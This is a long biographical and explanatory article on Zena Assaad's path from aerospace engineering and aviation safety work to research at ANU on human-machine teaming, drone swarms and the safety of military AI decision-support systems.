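# Zena Assaad: from aerospace engineering to research on military autonomy

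## Aerospace training and work in civil aviation

Zena Assaad is an Australian engineer who studies the safety of military systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) and of autonomous systems, which are machines that carry out some tasks without step-by-step human direction. She trained as an aerospace engineer and worked in aviation before joining the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, where she is an associate professor. She is also a fellow of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

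Assaad earned a bachelor's degree in aerospace engineering and then a doctorate in the same field, according to UNIDIR's staff profile, *Zena Assaad*. The doctorate was on decision-making under uncertainty to support strategic air traffic flow management, according to ANU Reporter, the magazine of the Australian National University. Air traffic flow management matches the number of flights to the capacity of airports and airspace, often by delaying departures. The university's current profile of Assaad gives the topic only as "decision making under uncertainty".

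None of these biographies gives the university or year for either degree. They also omit the thesis's title, supervisors, methods and results, so the problem Assaad worked on can be explained, but not her answer to it.

### Planning flights before the weather is known

An airport can land only so many aircraft in an hour, and an aircraft that arrives before there is room for it has to circle and burn fuel. Airservices Australia manages the country's civil air traffic. Its *Ground Delay Program GDP Factsheet 1* lists the usual reasons for lost capacity: fog, thunderstorms, strong or gusty winds, broken taxiway pavement, faulty equipment, and reductions in Airservices' own service.

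The main remedy is to hold aircraft at their departure airport. Australia does this through a daily plan, the ground delay program, which runs for Melbourne, Sydney, Brisbane and Perth (Airservices Australia's *Air Traffic Flow Management*). Planners compare expected demand with expected capacity. They then publish a plan under which some aircraft wait on the ground for their turn to depart (Airservices Australia's *Ground Delay Program Factsheet*). The capacity figure depends on forecasts. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, Australia described how Airservices staff, government forecasters and airline meteorologists work together on the forecasts behind each airport's arrival rate (ICAO's *Collaborative Decision Making Between Australian Bureau of Meteorology, Airservices Australia*).

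The forecast may be wrong, and the decision cannot always be delayed to get a better one. An example with invented numbers, not taken from Assaad's thesis, shows the trade-off.

Suppose forty flights are due at an airport within the same hour. The airport can land all forty in clear weather but only twenty in fog. An hour's delay costs 1 unit per flight on the ground and 3 units in the air. The planner has to decide how many flights to hold on the ground before knowing whether fog will form.

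Holding twenty flights on the ground costs 20 units in any weather. If the planner holds none, the cost is 60 units if fog forms, because twenty aircraft circle for an hour, and zero if the sky stays clear. If the probability of fog is *p*, the expected cost of holding none is 60*p*. Ground holding therefore has the lower expected cost when *p* is more than one third. For example, holding none costs 12 units on average with a 20% chance of fog and 30 units with a 50% chance.

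With costs this simple, a compromise such as holding ten flights can't beat both holding all twenty and holding none. Holding *k* flights, for any number up to twenty, costs *k* + 3*p*(20 − *k*). Each extra flight held on the ground adds 1 unit for certain and saves 3*p* units on average, so if it is worth holding one flight, it is worth holding all twenty. The threshold of one third is the cost of waiting on the ground divided by the cost of waiting in the air. If fuel became more expensive and circling cost 5 units, the planner should start holding flights at a one-in-five chance of fog.

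A better forecast would be valuable here. A planner who knew the weather in advance would hold flights only on foggy days, at an average cost of 20*p*. With a one-third chance of fog, that is about 7 units, compared with 20 for the best choice made without knowing the weather. But a flight to Sydney takes roughly four hours from Perth and little more than an hour from Melbourne. The planner has to use an early forecast to decide whether to hold the Perth flight, but can wait for a later one before deciding on the Melbourne flight. The planner therefore faces a series of decisions, with different flights passing out of the planner's control at different times. Costs also become harder to calculate once passengers miss connections, crews reach their legal limits on working hours, and flights held back in one hour compete for landing slots in the next.

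Researchers were working on versions of this for Australian airports by the early 2000s. Filar and colleagues (2003) reported that tests on generated schedules resembling Sydney's traffic suggested an earlier ground-holding model could cut delays by 11% to 19%. Their own model added features of the real airport, including the option to cancel a flight whose delay would otherwise exceed a reasonable limit. Because the schedules were artificial, the percentages indicate potential reductions more than results achieved at any airport. They have no known connection with Assaad's thesis.

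It is hard to tell what time horizon her own work covered, because people in the field use "strategic" in more than one way. In a more detailed document, also titled *Air Traffic Flow Management*, Airservices Australia divides the work into three stages, and the strategic stage is the planning of airline schedules. Schemes at Sydney, Brisbane and Perth fit the schedule to each airport's declared capacity, not to what it can handle on the day. Airservices accounts for fog at the next stage, the pre-tactical one, when it draws up a ground delay program from forecast weather, runway availability and airport works, so the example above is not strategic by this definition.

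Academic researchers seem to use "strategic" differently. *Models and tools for strategic air traffic flow management*, the overview of a journal special issue, lists among the field's advances new ways of forecasting demand and the effects of weather, along with their uncertainties, "at the strategic horizon". It also mentions tools being developed for Australian traffic systems, among others. A doctorate on decisions under uncertainty fits this second sense better, but airlines' demand months ahead is uncertain too, and only the thesis itself could show which sense applies.

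### Three aviation jobs

Before joining ANU, Assaad was a liaison officer between civil and military airspace, worked on Australia's first satellite-based augmentation project, and was a research specialist at the national aviation regulator, according to ANU Reporter. *Dr Zena Assaad*, a biography from the speakers' agency Great Expectation, lists the same three jobs in the same order. The wording is so similar that both accounts probably come from one text, so the second is weak confirmation of the first.

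Neither source gives dates or durations for these jobs. The jobs may not be listed in chronological order, and any of them could have overlapped with her doctorate. The more recent ANU and UNIDIR profiles omit all three.

ANU Reporter describes Assaad's liaison job as "bridging the communication" between civil and military aviation, but doesn't name her employer or the airspace involved. Airliners and military aircraft share airspace but need different things from it. For example, an air force may need to close a block of airspace for an exercise, and airlines whose routes cross the block then have to fly around it, which takes more time and fuel. Someone has to pass on when the block will close and reopen, and what to do if either side's plans change.

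Satellite-based augmentation corrects small errors in satellite navigation. A receiver, such as the one in a phone, works out its position from the time that radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. Errors arise because the satellites' clocks drift, their orbits differ slightly from the predicted ones, and the upper atmosphere slows the signals by an amount that varies with place and time of day. The resulting position can be several metres out, which is harmless to a driver but matters to a pilot descending through cloud.

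An augmentation system corrects for this using ground receivers at precisely surveyed positions. Engineers can calculate each station's true distance from each satellite and compare it with the distance the signal implies. In a simplified case, if the signal puts a satellite 6 metres further away than it is, nearby users would subtract about 6 metres from their own measurement. Atmospheric error varies from city to city, so a central facility combines readings from many stations and sends the corrections up to a satellite in a fixed position above the equator. That satellite broadcasts them across the region, and suitable receivers apply them automatically.

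Besides improving accuracy, the same broadcast gives aircraft limits on how large the remaining error could be and warns them within seconds if a navigation satellite has become unreliable. Without the warning, a crew could follow a wrong position that looks normal, which is more dangerous than having no position. The warning allows pilots to use satellite guidance for the descent as well as the route, even at airports without ground-based landing equipment. There is no record of which part of this Assaad worked on.

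Her third employer, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority, is the regulator that sets safety rules for civil aviation in Australia and decides whether aircraft, operators and equipment comply with them. Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a system meets set requirements. The title "research specialist" suggests that Assaad studied questions for the authority and did not issue approvals herself, but neither biography describes the work.

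### Points of failure, redundancy and evidence

The jobs at the regulator and on the augmentation project both belong to a field usually called safety assurance, in which engineers have to show somebody else, with evidence and argument, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the engineering magazine Create Digital, an assurance specialist at Airservices describes the parent discipline, safety engineering, as identifying, evaluating and mitigating hazards in line with national and international standards.

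The engineers start from what the system has to do and ask how each function could fail. A navigation display, for instance, might go blank or show a wrong position. They judge how bad each failure would be and how often it might happen, and the worst outcomes have the strictest limits. Where one broken part would be enough to cause a disaster, they change the design, often by adding redundancy, a second means of doing the same job.

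Redundancy works well only if the two means fail for different reasons. If a computer fails once in 10,000 hours (again an invented figure), two such computers with unrelated faults would both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if one failure in every hundred comes from something they share, such as a mistake in identical software, they would fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often. Much of the work in a safety analysis is finding what supposedly separate parts have in common.

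Finally, the engineers present their safety case to the regulator. They list the hazards, the measures against each one, and the evidence from tests, calculations and service records that the measures work. The case covers only the stated use, so an operator who wants to fly the same aircraft elsewhere or for another purpose may have to reopen it.

Assaad has described safety in much the same terms. In *From code to command*, a podcast interview from her time as a senior lecturer at ANU, she told Miah Hammond-Errey that a big part of safety is "finding points of failure and putting in redundancy measures ...". In her view, engineers may not be able to find those points in AI, because the parts of a large software system affect one another and a fault in one can appear as a symptom somewhere else. They then don't know where to put the redundancy.

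Her example came from air traffic control. She said that a single incorrect waypoint, one of the named points that mark out an aircraft's route, set off a chain of failures that brought down a system across the UK, and that investigators took a long time to find the origin. She seems to have meant the failure of August 2023. If so, her summary is slightly off, because the waypoint was correct but shared its name with another thousands of kilometres away, and the software could not handle the duplicate. The backup system ran the same software on the same flight plan and also shut down. If anything, this strengthens her example, because it shows that redundancy did not prevent the failure.

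Assaad is more optimistic about drones. She told Hammond-Errey that a drone is essentially an aircraft, so engineers and regulators can start from decades of experience with aircraft and fill the gaps that autonomy and AI create. This seems right as a starting point, though the gaps may be large. As Assaad pointed out, traditional aircraft come with highly trained pilots, air traffic controllers and regulators, while almost anyone can fly a drone. Those people are part of what made aircraft safe, and applying aircraft rules to drones doesn't replace them. Her remarks on software also suggest that some of the gaps will be hard to find before something goes wrong.

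Assaad draws these comparisons between aviation and AI herself, but she offers them as points about engineering, not as lessons from her own jobs. Any closer link between her early career and her later research is an inference. ANU Reporter lists her jobs and her research areas without connecting them. One of those areas is "regulation and assurance of emerging technology capabilities", and her time at the regulator may have had something to do with it. The liaison job might explain an early familiarity with the armed forces. Her doctorate is harder to connect to her later research. A planner who may hold flights for fog knows what could go wrong and can estimate how likely it is, whereas the engineers Assaad describes often cannot say where an AI system will fail.

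## The move to ANU and to the safety of human-machine teams

### From aircraft software to a post in engineering

None of Assaad's profiles gives the year she joined ANU. Her earliest dated work in the university's research catalogue is a December 2020 conference paper on a subject close to her aviation jobs. In *Considerations for Assuring Software Systems of Autonomous Aircraft*, Assaad, Derwort and Daniell (2020) looked for gaps in the aviation standards that might apply to self-flying aircraft. Civil safety standards did not yet cover the software, and the authors wanted regulators to distinguish clearly between the software and the aircraft.

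That distinction would let software specialists judge software, but some failures don't fit clearly on either side of it. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software responded as designed to a faulty sensor reading.

The catalogue entry for *Considerations for Assuring Software Systems of Autonomous Aircraft* doesn't prove that Assaad was already on the ANU staff. The paper could be listed because of a co-author such as Katherine Daniell, who appears as a professor in *HDR supervisors*, the ANU School of Cybernetics' list of academics who supervise research students.

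ANU set up the School of Cybernetics in early 2021, alongside its schools of engineering and computing, according to Australasian Dance Collective's *Australian National University School of Cybernetics*. Its staff study whole systems of people, technology and environment rather than single technologies. A study of a delivery drone, for example, would cover the residents who hear it overhead as well as its motors and software. The name comes from a Greek word for steering, according to the school's *Cybernetic Studio*.

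Assaad has worked with people from the School of Cybernetics, but there is no good evidence that she worked in it. The clearest dated record is *Trust and communication in human-machine teaming*, a November 2022 paper that lists Assaad at the School of Engineering and her co-authors, Ibrahim and Williams, at the School of Cybernetics. The paper cites a 2020 book chapter that Elizabeth Williams wrote with a group including Daniell and Noel Derwort, Assaad's other co-author from that year. Assaad was therefore publishing with members of this group before the school existed, and she may have held a post among them before moving to engineering.

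ANU Reporter and a later profile from ANU's space institute, which mentions awards from 2023, both give her engineering title as senior research fellow. By 2025 she was a senior lecturer, the title Hammond-Errey used to introduce her. Australian universities usually put the two titles at the same grade, so this was probably a move from a research post to one with teaching, not a promotion.

One early project at this stage had little to do with aircraft or defence. In *End-of-Life of Software How is it Defined and Managed?*, Assaad and Henein (2022) asked how to decide when software has reached the end of its life, and what should happen to it then. Engineers have established ways of retiring a bridge or a nuclear plant. They watch for wear, rising costs or new hazards, then dismantle the structure so that it cannot harm whatever it was connected to. Software doesn't corrode, and its owners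 often stop updating it without retiring it. People may go on using it without security fixes, as they did with the Netscape browser, which volunteers continued under another name. Banks still depend on COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that fewer and fewer people can maintain.

Assaad and Henein proposed case studies and expert workshops, leading to a public tool for judging when to retire software. Their white paper is a plan and reports no results. One of its examples, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, also fits badly. Users taught Tay to post racist messages in 2016, but it was a new product and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. The example shows how users can change software, but not what happens after the owner abandons it.

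### The defence fellowship and the question of blame

While she was a senior research fellow, Assaad also held a fellowship with Trusted Autonomous Systems, a defence cooperative research centre that brings universities, companies and government together to work on autonomous systems that armed forces can rely on. The fellowship's dates and value are not on record, but it had ended by the time of the profile that mentions her 2023 awards. That profile also lists her as a fellow of the Australian Army Research Centre. UNIDIR describes her work under both fellowships only in general terms, as research on the safety of critical technologies with a focus on systems engineering.

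In *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022) acknowledged Australian government funding through the centre but did not mention the fellowship. They asked who should be legally responsible when a person and a machine, working together for an armed force, do something unlawful. They used legal and conceptual analysis, with invented scenarios based on existing technology.

In one scenario, a pilot attacks a convoy because sensor drones have assessed the vehicles as legitimate targets. An investigation later finds that the drones misread their data and that the convoy was carrying refugees. The pilot believed the target was lawful, which makes it hard to prove the guilty mind that serious crimes usually require. A court can't punish the drones, and their designers may have had no way of foreseeing the mistake.

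Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The usual argument is that people lose control over machines that learn, so it would be unjust to blame people for what the machines do. A common answer is to keep a human involved in the decision. Walker-Munro and Assaad reply that this does not safeguard against failure. The convoy shows why, since a human was involved in that decision and acted on information from the machines.

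They propose that liability should depend on how the person and the machine interacted in the particular case. It would then matter whether the drones had indicated any uncertainty, whether the pilot had time to check, and whether anyone had trained the pilot to question them. This seems more promising than a fixed rule that the operator, or the manufacturer, is always to blame. But a court would need a detailed record of the exchanges between the pilot and the drones, which armed forces may not keep or may refuse to release. The scenarios are also hypothetical, so they can show where the law is unclear but not how judges would decide.

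Assaad was meanwhile working on the risks of such teams from the engineering side. In June 2022 she presented a seven-page paper, *A proposed risk categorisation model for human-machine teaming*, at a workshop in France. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, cites two more of her papers. She wrote the first, *Ethics and Safety of Human-Machine Teaming* (2023), with Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken, and the second, from 2024, alone. The 2024 title refers to "assuring the humans", which suggests that she had begun to ask for evidence about the people in a team as well as the machines. Both papers appeared at a symposium on trustworthy autonomous systems. The symposium shares the initials TAS with the Australian centre, but that alone doesn't show that the papers came from her fellowship.

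### What counts as a team

Lawyers can't assign responsibility within a human-machine team until they know what counts as one, and Walker-Munro and Assaad found no agreed definition. One definition they considered requires a goal that neither the human nor the machine could achieve alone. This would exclude a person and a computer who share the driving of a car, because people and some computers can each drive without the other. Another definition requires the human and the machine to make up for each other's limits as they pursue shared goals. They applied this one to an armed drone and its remote operator. The two work toward the same goal, but their relationship looks more like supervision than teamwork.

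Military definitions differ too. The Australian Army's refers to "tactical outputs that neither machines nor people could deliver independently", while Britain's refers to integrating people, AI and robots into fighting systems. The US Department of Defense had no strict definition, so Walker-Munro and Assaad had to infer what it meant by the term from projects such as one on brain-machine interfaces. The definitions probably differ partly because each organisation describes what it hopes to build or buy.

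They answered that communication has to run both ways, defining a team as "a bi-directional combination of human and machine capabilities" working towards an aligned goal. The definition apparently draws on unpublished work by Assaad. But their armed drone also has two-way communication, since it sends pictures to the operator, who sends back commands. So two-way communication can't be what separates teamwork from supervision, though it may be necessary for a team.

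The definition Assaad gave Hammond-Errey in 2025 is better on both counts. She described people and machines achieving something that neither could "effectively" achieve alone. The word "effectively" makes the definition fit the car example, since a person and a computer might each be able to drive but drive more safely together. She also emphasized interdependence. Most use of machines is one-sided, she said, whereas in a team the person and the machine each wait for information from the other.

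Hammond-Errey asked how this differed from using a chatbot. Assaad replied that chatbots are a very good example of teaming because both parties have to put in substantial effort. She said she never expects to use ChatGPT's first answer and knows she will have to work to improve it.

Whether that is teaming depends on how the person uses the chatbot. Someone who asks it for the capital of Peru is using a reference tool. Someone who drafts a report with it, corrects its errors, supplies facts it lacked and takes up some of its suggestions has a better claim to be teaming, because each contribution changes the next one. Assaad's definition seems to require that each side's work depends on what the other has just contributed, and that the result is better for it. Effort alone isn't enough, since digging a garden with a blunt spade takes effort, and neither is waiting for each other, since a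 cash machine and its customer do that. On this definition, "team" describes a way of working, so the same chatbot can be part of a team at one time and not at another.

### Does "team" promise too much?

Some researchers doubt that a machine belongs in a team at all. The subtitle of Boy's (2025) talk, *Is the machine a partner or a tool?*, describes the question as a major issue for the field. A machine does not, in any ordinary sense, understand a goal, care whether it is reached or take the blame if it isn't, as human teammates can. Yet *Trusted Partners*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the US military's vision of intelligent machines as trusted partners and not only as tools.

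UNIDIR's *Human–AI Teaming* (2023), a notice for an online meeting, states that the concept doesn't imply that humans and AI do equal work or bear equal responsibility. Assaad's published views are compatible with this. She told Hammond-Errey that AI is not intelligent in the human sense and that people still make all the decisions about technology. She and her co-authors wrote in the trust paper that humans set the team's goals and that trust in such a team is "usually one-sided", because the machine has no notion of trust.

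The reply saves the definition, but the word can still mislead people who never read it, and even careful authors are at risk. Walker-Munro and Assaad describe the death of Kenji Urada, a Japanese worker killed in 1981 by a hydraulic arm that was still switched on during maintenance. They say the system misinterpreted Urada's actions as an attempt to damage the arm. Industrial robots of that period carried out programmed movements and could not recognise an attack. Describing the robot as a colleague who misunderstood draws attention away from the power switch and the safety barriers.

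On a road or a battlefield, relying too much on a machine "teammate" is dangerous. Ibrahim and colleagues examined this problem in self-driving cars, some of which drive themselves under set conditions but need a human ready to take over. A driver who trusts the computer too much may not react in time, and one who trusts it too little may take control unnecessarily. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software was having trouble classifying the person crossing the road while the human operator was looking at a screen, and neither had information about what the other was doing.

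Memunat Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that designers should aim for machines that deserve trust in the places where people will use them, not just machines that people trust. Drivers in different countries follow different unwritten rules, so a signal that reassures people in one city might confuse them in another. The article is a perspective based on existing research and includes no new experiment. Ibrahim, then a doctoral student, reviewed the literature and wrote the first draft. Assaad contributed to the structure, the material on teaming and communication, and parts of the text.

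They pass on a recommendation from earlier research to make automation more humanlike, with attention to users' preferences. That could help people cooperate with a machine, but it might also encourage the excessive trust they warn about. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites evidence that trust in technology may differ from trust in other people. If so, designers can't just copy what works between human colleagues. The objection to "team" is therefore strongest as a point about design and training. An organisation can use Assaad's definition safely if it also tells its staff clearly what the machine cannot do.

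### What the divers noticed

Assaad's most concrete example of dividing work between people and machines is a research project with the Australian Institute of Marine Science, which monitors the Great Barrier Reef. She told Hammond-Errey that she did the project "a few years ago". The institute collects far more data than its staff can easily process and wanted to understand what would happen if AI helped with the analysis.

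Its staff worried about losing what the divers knew. Divers who survey the reef know it well and, while collecting the planned data, notice other things, such as slight discolouration in some of the coral. Assaad says these details make up a substantial part of the assessment. The staff feared that an automated system would miss them, and Assaad thinks AI does not capture nuance well.

That last claim is probably too broad. Image software can learn to measure discolouration once somebody has decided that it matters and supplied examples. Details that nobody thought to list are harder to catch. Suppose a program sorts photographs of coral into healthy, bleached and dead. A diver who sees an unfamiliar pale ring can write it down and go back for another look, whereas the program will put the picture into one of its three groups. A more flexible system might describe the ring, but only if the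 camera had been pointing at it.

It therefore matters which job the institute automates. If software sorts the photographs and divers still make the surveys, the institute saves time and still benefits from what the divers notice, as long as somebody reads their notes. If cameras replace the divers as well, some observations will never enter the data, and better analysis cannot recover them. Assaad drew a similar lesson for intelligence agencies. She thinks AI will help them filter large amounts of information, as long as analysts learn not to accept its first output.

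Her account of the project is brief and appears to be the only public one. She did not say when the project took place, how she gathered the staff's concerns, or whether the institute later adopted the technology. Her account is good evidence that experienced staff had this worry, but not of how often software would have missed what the divers saw.

### The drone research community and awards

Assaad kept up her interest in aviation alongside this work. In 2022 she founded a national community of practice for research on drones and advanced air mobility (new kinds of air transport, such as electric air taxis), according to Great Expectation. The community was meant to unite the federal government, industry and universities around one research agenda that would serve national policy priorities.

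There is a good case for such a group, because without coordination a university studying drone noise, a company testing collision avoidance and a regulator needing evidence on both may each learn too late what the others required. There is no public account of the community's membership or budget, or of whether it ever agreed on an agenda. Assaad founded and chaired the community. A biography in *Responsible by Design* (2025), published by the Dutch security think tank HCSS, still listed both roles in September 2025. It may have been out of date, because it also listed her as a current Army fellow, months after Hammond-Errey had described that fellowship as past. Her current ANU and UNIDIR profiles do not mention the community.

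In 2023 she won a Women in AI award for defence and intelligence in the Asia-Pacific and a global award for emerging aviation technologies from the organisation Women and Drones. She was also on that year's list of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics and held a science residency with the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. The Australian National University also lists, without dates, a place in AI Magazine's top ten women in AI in the Asia-Pacific and a technology stewardship award from Vogue Australia.

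## Research for the Australian Army on swarms and decision support

Assaad's fellowship with the Australian Army Research Centre seems to have begun around 2023 and had ended by some point in 2025. No public source gives its exact dates, funding or duties. The centre's biography of her lists two articles, both on swarms, but doesn't say whether she wrote them as a fellow.

### Teams, swarms and their goals

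Assaad's longer article, *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), uses the Army's "hyper-teaming" project as its practical case. The project combines air and land robots for surveillance and reconnaissance. The robots look for targets and report to people, who decide the order of movement and what to watch first. Some robots work in a team with people, and others form a swarm, a group of machines, usually of the same type, that coordinate towards a shared goal.

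In Assaad's account, a human-machine team can mix members with different abilities, such as a soldier, a ground robot and a drone, each able to do its own job alone. The members of a swarm all have the same capability, and the swarm's overall behaviour emerges from many small exchanges between them. People in a team have to arrange who tells whom what, when and in what form, whereas a "resilient" swarm handles this internally.

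Assaad illustrates resilience with a group of drones mapping a large area. If each drone has its own patch and one crashes, the map has a gap. In a resilient, or self-healing, swarm, the other drones divide up the missing patch. She treats the first group as many agents with local goals and the second as one agent with a global goal.

She also says that members of a resilient swarm could not operate successfully alone, and concludes that swarms are generally more robust than teams. That doesn't follow, because a mapping drone may work well alone, and the swarm survives a crash because any drone can replace any other. If the drones couldn't work alone, losing one would do more damage.

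Assaad calls the goals of people and machines "aligned" rather than "shared", because a commander's goals are mostly qualitative and a machine's have to be numerical. A commander may want to know whether a valley is safe to cross. An engineer has to turn that question into a quantity a drone can maximise, such as the area photographed per hour. The drone could score well while flying too high for its pictures to show a person under a tree. Every drone could then meet its goal while the team failed. This is one way to read Assaad's warning that badly defined goals can produce unexpected behaviour.

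She gives four rules for defining goals. A goal should be specific enough for everyone to read it the same way, and it should be clear whether it belongs to one machine or the whole group. It needs a time limit, because when one agent returns data after 10 minutes and another after 30, the difference may make the information unusable. Finally, it should be measurable, with a yes-or-no answer to whether the machines have achieved it.

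The last rule is hard to apply to a search. A commander can answer yes or no when asked whether a drone has photographed a square kilometre, but not whether it has found everyone there, because nobody knows how many people it missed. A commander who follows the rule strictly may end up measuring the area photographed, even though the goal is to find people.

### From two drones to twenty

Assaad expects three difficulties as a group grows: judging risk, delay and communication. Civil engineers usually try to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", but what is practicable differs in combat, and planners have to consider how a fault in one machine would affect the rest. Delay arises because people decide more slowly than machines and may hold up machines that have deadlines.

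She writes that combining teams and swarms makes communication "exponentially" more complex, but gives no calculation. If every member can communicate with every other, a group of one operator and two drones has 3 possible links, and one with twenty drones has 210. The number of links rises steeply, but roughly with the square of the group's size rather than exponentially. A swarm that coordinates itself might need only one link to the operator.

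Her framework has five headings: agency, goals, information, communication and interdependencies. She adapted them from an earlier model of risk in human-machine teams, apparently her own from 2022. A hypothetical case shows what a user would do under each heading.

Suppose one operator has two drones, each of which takes 20 minutes to search a square kilometre for people, and the Army now wants the same operator to search 20 square kilometres with 20 drones.

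Under agency, the planners establish whether the drones are independent or form a self-healing swarm. If they are independent, someone has to monitor twenty goals, and a crash leaves one square unsearched. A self-healing swarm has one goal, and after a crash the other nineteen drones each search about 5% more ground, so the search takes about 21 minutes.

Under goals, the planners list the coordinates, the type of image, the deadline and how to confirm that the search is complete. If the deadline is exactly 20 minutes, a single crash would make the search a failure even if the swarm covered all the ground, so they should allow some slack.

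Under information, the planners identify which reports are critical to safety and how to check them in time. Suppose a patrol will act on reported sightings, so the operator has to check each one. If each drone reports a sighting every five minutes and a check takes 30 seconds, ten drones take up all of the operator's time, and twenty would need ten minutes of checking every five minutes. Assaad allows for a mixture of human and digital checks, so software might screen some sightings, but the planners would need evidence that it was good enough. She points to aviation, where regulators require standardised real-time checks on position data. Satellite augmentation, which she once worked on, provides such checks.

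The planners address communication by deciding whether the operator receives twenty separate reports or one combined picture, and who passes the sightings to the patrol. They address interdependencies by mapping which members rely on which others and finding the points where one failure would stop the rest. The operator is the most obvious such point here, because every sighting has to pass through that person.

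With the framework, then, planners would find the bottleneck before anyone flew a drone. But it doesn't include a way to fix the problem or a limit on how many drones one person should supervise. Assaad also leaves out trust and ethics, which were in the earlier model, as beyond the scope of a technical article. She says that trust affects safety, and the omission matters here because an operator who can't keep up will be tempted to accept sightings without checking them.

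Assaad applies the framework to hyper-teaming on paper but reports no trial. There is no evidence yet that planners who use it have fewer accidents, or that two planners using it would reach the same answers. Other researchers have tried to measure how many robots one person can supervise, which they call "fan-out". The figure of ten in the example is a crude estimate of it. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, developed and empirically validated a new fan-out model. According to Perkins, older models were too optimistic, partly because they confused what a robot can do with how the person behaves. Ten is therefore probably too high. A model like this could supply the number that Assaad's framework lacks. The framework also covers matters that a single number can't, such as goals and communication.

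### Where agency lies in a swarm

*Conceptualising Agency in Swarms*, a shorter, undated article for the centre's website, contains the same four rules for goals and may be an earlier version of part of the framework. Assaad's example is a 2023 demonstration by the Army's robotics office, in which one swarm of drones carried out surveillance while another jammed enemy communications.

In the framework article, she uses a fairly modest definition of an agent as anything that can act independently, react to its surroundings and pursue a goal. A robot's degree of agency depends on how autonomous it is. She concludes that where agency lies varies between swarms, depending on their design. If each surveillance drone has a fixed area, the individual drones are the agents, but if the drones can redistribute the work after a loss, the swarm is the agent.

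Assaad contrasts robots with natural swarms, which she says consist of entirely independent agents. This is doubtful for ants, her own example. A worker ant does badly alone and usually doesn't reproduce. Some biologists treat the whole colony as a single organism, so the question of whether a swarm is one agent or many also arises in nature.

She doesn't discuss legal or moral responsibility, but she says that people set the goals of robotic swarms, whether local or global. Calling a swarm an agent in her sense therefore describes how it coordinates, and is no reason to blame it instead of the people who set its goals.

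The design could still affect how easily investigators trace a mistake. Suppose a surveillance swarm reports a building as empty when a family is sheltering inside. If each drone had a fixed area, investigators could find out which drone covered the building and who assigned it there. In a self-healing swarm, the drones might have redrawn the areas several times since a person last approved them. Investigators would need a log of every change, and the important human decision might have been to approve the rules for redrawing the areas.

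### The special issue and the article with Hepworth

In 2026 Assaad co-edited a special issue of the *Australian Army Journal* on the safety, law and ethics of military AI with Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law, and Neil Renic, who studies the ethics of war. Its twelve articles cover subjects including procurement, testing, legal review and joint development with allies. In their introduction, the editors say that AI may change the "choice architecture" of military decisions. Commanders might still make the final choice, but software would influence which options they saw, how those options were presented and how long they had to decide. The editors ask whether people in such a system can be more than "morally inert actioning devices".

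Assaad's own contribution is "AI-DSS and the Erosion of Technical Integrity", written with Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth. An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to analyse information or recommend options to a human decision-maker. Hepworth has a doctorate in computer science and directs the Army's robotics office, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025). He helped write the 2022 Army paper from which Assaad took a definition of swarm intelligence.

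The journal's web page for the issue gives only the article's title and authors, and the editors' introduction doesn't summarise it. Neither shows how Assaad and Hepworth define technical integrity, what evidence they offer that decision-support systems erode it, or what remedy they propose.

The term has an established meaning in Australian defence engineering, where it refers to whether equipment is fit for service, safe and compliant with environmental rules. If Assaad and Hepworth use it in this sense, AI software might be a problem because engineers approve equipment in a particular configuration for a particular use. A supplier might later update the model behind a decision-support system, or a headquarters might start using a planning tool to choose targets. The original test results would then no longer describe the system in use, even though nothing had visibly broken. This is one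 possible reading of the title, and Assaad and Hepworth may make a different argument.

The Army sponsors and publishes this work. The *Australian Army Journal* (2026) appears by authority of the Chief of Army and is sponsored by Head Land Capability, a senior Army post. The Department of Defence also funded an ANU project on AI in decisions to go to war, and *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025) lists Assaad among the project's researchers. These connections are relevant, but they don't show that anyone influenced the findings. The special issue's introduction is openly sceptical about buying military AI quickly.

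### Do these systems improve decisions?

According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), most military decision-support systems that use AI are still in development, though armed forces have begun to field some. The systems can help identify friendly and enemy forces, plan routes, allocate supplies and suggest courses of action.

Another article in the Army's journal, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, has some of the most relevant evidence on whether soldiers would make better decisions with these systems. It begins with optimists, who expect more precise targeting, faster decisions and fewer civilian deaths, and pessimists, who expect automation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to a computer's output. Pessimists also worry that soldiers will take less care if they can blame the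 machine, and will gradually lose the skill of making moral decisions themselves.

The researchers tested an assumption both sides share, that soldiers will pay attention to the system at all. They recruited 81 trainee officers, who each watched twelve short films on a computer screen in the role of a gunner protecting a patrol. In each film, a stranger appeared, carrying a weapon or something harmless such as a phone or camera, and the participant chose whether to shoot. The rules of engagement determined the correct choice. Some films had labels like those that image-recognition software produces, some of which were wrong.

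The labels did not detectably improve or worsen the participants' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think this was because the participants were confident enough in what they could see for themselves, and they sensibly warn against assuming that the same would happen in battle. The 81 participants each watched twelve films and made fewer than a thousand decisions in total, so the experiment could have missed a change of a few percentage points, which would matter a great deal in a war. The participants could also see the stranger, whereas an officer at headquarters who receives a list of suggested targets drawn from thousands of intercepted messages cannot see the targets and may have little choice but to rely on the software.

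The result therefore gives little reassurance about the systems that most worry pessimists. It counts more against the assumption that giving soldiers AI will improve their decisions, because correct labels didn't help in a task similar to those such software is meant for.

### Speed and safeguards

The argument for rapidly adopting military AI starts from competition. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, also published by the Army Research Centre, West, Keene and colleagues say that the side that adapts faster gains the advantage in war. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) likewise presents AI as a source of military advantage and of better, timelier decisions.

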